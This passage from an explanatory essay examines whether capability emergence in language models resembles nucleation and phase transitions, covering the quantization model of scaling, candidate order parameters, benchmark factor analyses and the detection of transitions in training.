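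A barrier that grows with the whole network would, by itself, make larger models acquire capabilities later, whereas a larger volume of supercooled water freezes earlier. Larger language models usually acquire capabilities earlier in training, which counts against such a barrier unless scale also strengthens the driving force enough to compensate.

Rubin and colleagues call specialised neurons droplets, but they say that the spatial sense of the word "is not relevant in this case". Each neuron in their network crosses its own barrier, which is proportional to the length of the input. To approach the limit of a very large system, they double the input length whenever they quadruple the number of neurons, so each neuron's barrier doubles too. Each neuron that specialises makes it less favourable for the others to specialise, whereas a molecule that joins a droplet above the critical size makes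 it easier for the next to stay.

Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied cases between near-neighbour and mean-field interactions. In *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, they simulated the collapse of a square grid in which each point also depends on one other point within a chosen distance, and fails if that point fails. They removed some points at random and followed the resulting failures.

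When the dependency range was below 8 grid spacings, the grid broke down through a continuous transition. At longer ranges, damage built up slowly in one area about as wide as the range, then became a hole that spread across the whole grid. The range set the size of the smallest hole that could spread. Increasing the range eightfold made the slow stage last about four times as long, but the hole then spread eight times as fast. When the range approached the width of the grid, the smallest hole that could spread was as large as the grid, so the whole grid collapsed at once.

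This is nucleation in a broader sense than the classical one. The spreading hole has no surface tension, and the duration of the slow stage followed a skewed bell curve rather than the exponential distribution expected for a single random barrier crossing. But the result shows that a small piece can grow on its own only if the range of interactions is much shorter than the system's size.

The strength of an interaction matters as well as its range. In *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026) simulated a material in which each segment heats those around it when it stops superconducting. They found the same three regimes as the range increased. But heat that spreads further warms each place less, and in one set-up long-range coupling made the superconducting state more stable. To find the effective range in a neural network,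 a researcher would therefore have to measure how strongly its parts affect one another as well as which ones are connected.

A transformer has little obvious locality of this kind. Attention heads in the same layer have no order, so no head is nearer to one than to another. Each head adds its output to a vector that all later layers can read, which is closer to mean field than to a liquid. Layers do form a sequence, but a row of changed layers would have only two ends however long it was. If only the mismatch at the ends raised the free energy, the free energy would peak at a single changed layer and fall with each layer added, so the critical size would be one.

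Circuits might provide locality if their heads depend mainly on one another. But Dong counted only two to six necessary heads in the Pythia circuits he tested, too few for a circuit to have an interior distinct from its surface. If each head instead depended strongly on several others scattered through the network, nearly every head in a growing group would have links outside it, and the penalty for those links would grow as fast as the group.

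Dong reports one possible sign of a growing front. The fraction of a material that has transformed by time *t* often follows 1 − exp(−*Btᵐ*). The exponent *m* is 3 if existing nuclei grow in three dimensions at a steady speed, and 4 if new ones also keep forming. Dong's artificial circuits gave an exponent of 1.16, which he interprets as growth along a single front. But an exponent of 1 also describes ordinary learning without a front, in which the remaining error shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step.

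## Capabilities have no single order parameter

Any comparison with condensation needs an order parameter, a quantity that tells the two phases apart. For water this is density. At 22 °C, liquid water is about 50,000 times as dense as the vapour in equilibrium with it, and density identifies a droplet equally well in a cloud, in a turbine or on a window. Researchers have not agreed on such a quantity for a language model's capabilities.

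### Why the transition of a model is undefined

Researchers score arithmetic by counting exact answers, translation by comparing the wording with a reference, and coding by running the program. These scores have no common unit, and they start to rise at different scales. In the cases Wei and colleagues collected, scores for three-digit addition first rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, while those for truthfulness did so only at 280 billion.

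Researchers can also rescore the same answers with a different metric, which sometimes turns a jump into a gradual rise. Two teams studying the same models could therefore place the transition at different model sizes, or disagree about whether there was one, without either making a mistake.

Even an undisputed jump need not mark a new phase. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may fail every test until someone writes its last loop, and then pass them all because it is complete.

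### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

One response is to assume a very large number of separate order parameters instead of one. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most useful quanta first, and a larger network learns more of them in the same order.

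They also assume that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The share of predictions that need the *k*-th quantum is

*p*ₖ = *k*^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1),

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a prediction has a loss of *b* before the network learns the quantum it needs and *a* afterwards. Once the network has learned the first *n* quanta, its average loss is

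*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

When *n* is large, the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over the missing quanta is close to the area under the same curve from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^−α/α. The loss is therefore approximately

*L*ₙ ≈ *a* + (*b* − *a*)*n*^−α/(αζ(α+1)),

so the part above the floor *a* falls as *n*^−α. The table works this out for α = 1.

| Quanta learned | Predictions still missing their quantum | Share of the remaining excess loss that the next quantum removes |
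|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Every quantum produces a jump, but the next quantum removes a share of only about α/*n*, so the jumps soon become too small to see. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's total number of parameters *N*, and loss also follows a smooth power law in *N*.

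If a capability depends on one quantum, its threshold size depends on how often that quantum is needed to predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of six Pythia models fell as *N*^−α, with α = 0.083. At that value, a quantum that is ten times as rare needs about eight times as many parameters. Gu and colleagues' rule for facts has the same form, but its measured power is 1.152, compared with 1 + α = 1.083 here.

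The quantization model assumes that each quantum is either learned completely or not at all. The cause could be a barrier, a saddle point or a shortage of capacity, so the model does not depend on nucleation. To extend the model to training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, with no random wait.

### Testing the quantization model

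Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. They combined 500 versions of the hidden-position parity problem into one dataset, in which the frequencies of the versions followed a power law. As they increased the network's size, training time or data, the loss on each version fell abruptly, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law.

Real text is a harder test because nobody has a list of its quanta. To look for them, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about -1.24, while the theory predicted -1.08.

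Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this power at 0.2 or more and count the result as agreeing with the theory. But the result hardly tests it, because α is this power minus 1 and could therefore be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take about 30 million times as many quanta if α is 0.04 and five times as many if it is 0.44.

They also examined how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. On some tokens it fell sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, and concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. This part of the theory is hard to refute, because enough small quanta can approximate any smooth curve. Training several models of each size with different random seeds would at least show whether the sharp drops are noise.

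Later experiments on artificial tasks support the basic picture. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies. The loss on each task fell abruptly, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop on a single task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

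Other results from the same work complicate the idea of a fixed list. When a task combined two parity problems, its loss could fall to an intermediate plateau and later drop again, so one capability had two transitions. Minniti and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to one was a step towards the other. Networks learned the simpler task first when the two appeared about equally often. When the more complex task appeared five times as often, they mostly learned it first, without using the simpler one. The order in which networks learn quanta therefore depends on the training data as well as on the tasks. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

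*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) challenges the all-or-nothing assumption. In the study, networks began gradually building internal features well before they suddenly mastered a task, so a quantum that looks indivisible in the score may have formed piece by piece.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which the network starts learning each skill when it has finished the one before. In this model, the loss falls at the same rate with training steps as with network size, which is closer to published results. Researchers still build on the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a formula for the joint effect of model size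 and the amount of non-repeated text.

The order in which language models acquire capabilities also seems partly predictable. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of nine models from four families, saved during training, on 91 simple tasks. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, and multistep arithmetic came late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Tasks that combined two or more others usually came after those tasks, whereas the original quantization model treats quanta as independent.

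The agreement depends on how Liu and colleagues defined the moment a capability appears. It held when they used a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but not when they used a fraction of each model's own best score. The second definition is closer to how physicists locate a transition, which is by where a quantity changes, regardless of the level it reaches. The first mainly measures when a task becomes feasible, and accuracy on a harder task may take longer to reach 80% even without an abrupt change.

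### Order parameters for single circuits

The objection is much weaker for a narrow capability whose mechanism is known. In Lavie and colleagues' copying network, attention to the previous token distinguishes the two states and has the same meaning regardless of the amount of training data. In Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiments, transplanting the attention weights restored most of the capability, which suggests that such quantities can cause a capability as well as indicate it.

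Rescoring also matters less when a quantity truly jumps. If the density of water jumps at some pressure, its logarithm and its cube jump at the same pressure. A smooth, one-to-one rescoring can make a steep rise look gentle, but it can't create or remove a gap between two values. A pass mark can create a gap, so it is a poor order parameter.

Researchers could test for a first-order transition by measuring one capability in several ways, such as the attention pattern, the probability of the right answer and the effect of removing an attention head. All the measures that distinguish the two states should jump at the same setting in a first-order transition, but they can change fastest at different settings in a crossover. Above water's critical pressure, for example, the density generally changes fastest at a different temperature from the one where the heat capacity peaks.

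None of this provides an order parameter for coding or translation, which depend on many circuits. Even if each circuit has a clear transition, the overall score on the task may not show one.

### One general factor, and whether it jumps

Benchmark scores might still supply a common order parameter, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 even for those in different categories.

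Statisticians often summarise such patterns with the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that captured 75%. The two results are not independent, since both use scores from the same leaderboard.

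Earlier work also suggested that no single variable describes capabilities. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues described models by a few principal components, which they matched to topics such as reasoning and coding. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the analysis with 32 benchmarks instead of five. Five components captured about 97% of the variance, but these components no longer matched clear topics.

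A single factor does not capture all the differences between models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, borderline component that is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04, although some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. Zhu used other tests to predict scores on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. Three factors explained 81% of the variance and a single average explained 77%, but the single average did better with some prediction methods.

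Scores can also correlate because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Similarly, compressing a gas raises its pressure, density and refractive index together, even if none of it condenses. Strong correlations therefore do not show that models have two phases.

The general factor behaves more like a control parameter than an order parameter. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fits the expected score on each benchmark with a logistic curve,

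score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's index, *b* the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* its steepness. The index runs along the horizontal axis, and each benchmark rises at its own point on it.

The index jumped once, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump on three of four measures, after which reasoning models progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

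But the horizontal axis in that analysis is date, and several things changed at about the same time, including the training method and the amount of computation per answer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the index and V3 scores 133.1, and the 90% intervals do not overlap. That gain equals about a year of progress at the slower rate, with no increase in the number of parameters.

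Comparing models of different sizes from one family is a better test of whether the index jumps with size. The Qwen2.5-Coder models suggest that it does not.

| Parameters, in billions | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 63–99 |
| 1.5 | 102 | 88–111 |
| 3 | 107 | 94–115 |
| 7 | 113 | 102–119 |
| 14 | 116 | 107–122 |
| 32 | 119 | 110–124 |

The index rises from each model size to the next, by amounts that mostly shrink as the models grow. The largest rise is at the small end, where the scores are least certain. A jump between two of these sizes is still possible, but the data can be explained without one.

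### What a shared S-shape shows

A 2025 workshop paper, *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, instead looks for one curve that fits many capabilities. It describes each capability by an S-shaped curve with its own threshold and sharpness. This form passed 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 capabilities, and its predictions were four times as accurate as a power law's. Curves from different network designs also fell close to a single curve, which explained 94% of the variance.

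If these results hold up, they are useful for forecasting, but an S-shape is weak evidence of a phase transition. Any score that starts at a floor, rises and ends at a ceiling traces some kind of S. A power law can't take that shape, so it is easy to find a curve that fits better. Each logistic curve in Epoch AI's index also has one threshold and one steepness, and using these curves doesn't require assuming a phase transition.

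Different causes can produce nearly the same S-shaped curve. If a test contains many questions and models learn each one at a different size, with those sizes spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, the total score follows the cumulative bell curve, which with suitable scaling differs from a logistic curve by less than 1 percentage point everywhere. The nucleation formula 1 − exp(−λ*T*), plotted against the logarithm of λ, is less symmetrical, but a logistic curve can still match it to within about 5 points. The three curves would be hard to distinguish using noisy benchmark scores from a few model sizes.

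Curves are also easy to align if each has its own threshold and sharpness, because shifting and stretching them removes most of their differences. Physicists take such a collapse as strong evidence when a few shared constants align curves from systems of many sizes. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* connects its curves with three theories, including mean-field transitions and noise-driven barrier crossing. These theories predict different changes in the curve with system size and training time, and its shape alone is not enough to choose between them.

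### Detecting a change without choosing what to measure

Physicists also find it hard to choose an order parameter for an unfamiliar system. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid the choice by comparing the probabilities of all the texts a model might write. They vary one setting, such as the training step, and estimate these probabilities on either side of each value. One of their measures adds up the absolute differences between the two sides and halves the total. If a model answers "True" 10% of the time on one side and 90% on the other, and "False" otherwise, the result is 0.8. A peak in this measure marks a possible transition.

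In one test, the team asked models whether a number was larger than 42 and varied the number. A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions showed a clear peak at 42, while the models without such training showed none. When the prompt was just a number, Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 onward as two. The method can therefore detect a real change that is unrelated to a new capability.

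Arnold and colleagues also compared saved copies of a Pythia model. With short prompts, they found peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the outputs changed in a single copy and then returned almost to what they had been, so the peaks did not mark lasting phase changes. Averaging over six copies on each side reduced the effect of such outliers and left a peak near step 80,000, about when the weights in one layer changed rapidly.

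Some peaks came at different steps for different prompts, which fits the view that a model has many separate transitions. The method doesn't require choosing a score, but it does require choosing prompts and how many copies to average. It also does not distinguish a first-order transition from a continuous one or a fast crossover.

### How far the objection reaches

The comparison with nucleation could still hold if capabilities need several order parameters. A crystal that forms in two steps needs one for density and another for structure. Mixtures of gases also have no single condensation point. When air cools at normal pressure, its water vapour condenses long before its oxygen and nitrogen, which stay gaseous down to about −190 °C. Nucleation theory still applies to each substance, and it could similarly apply to one circuit in a network and not to another.

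A chemist knows what to measure before cooling the air, whereas researchers studying a network usually have to discover the relevant circuit before they can measure it, often by studying a model that already has the capability. That makes it hard to predict a new capability from its order parameter, even if the capability appears through a true transition.

For a broad capability such as coding, there may be no single transition to predict. Its score could still rise abruptly if the network learns the last few necessary parts at nearly the same time. Michaud and colleagues expect sharp rises when the quanta a task needs lie close together on the list, and gradual ones when they are far apart.

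The objection does rule out a single threshold for all capabilities. The closest candidate is the loss threshold that Du and colleagues reported, but it applied to only four of their twelve tests and depends on the training text.
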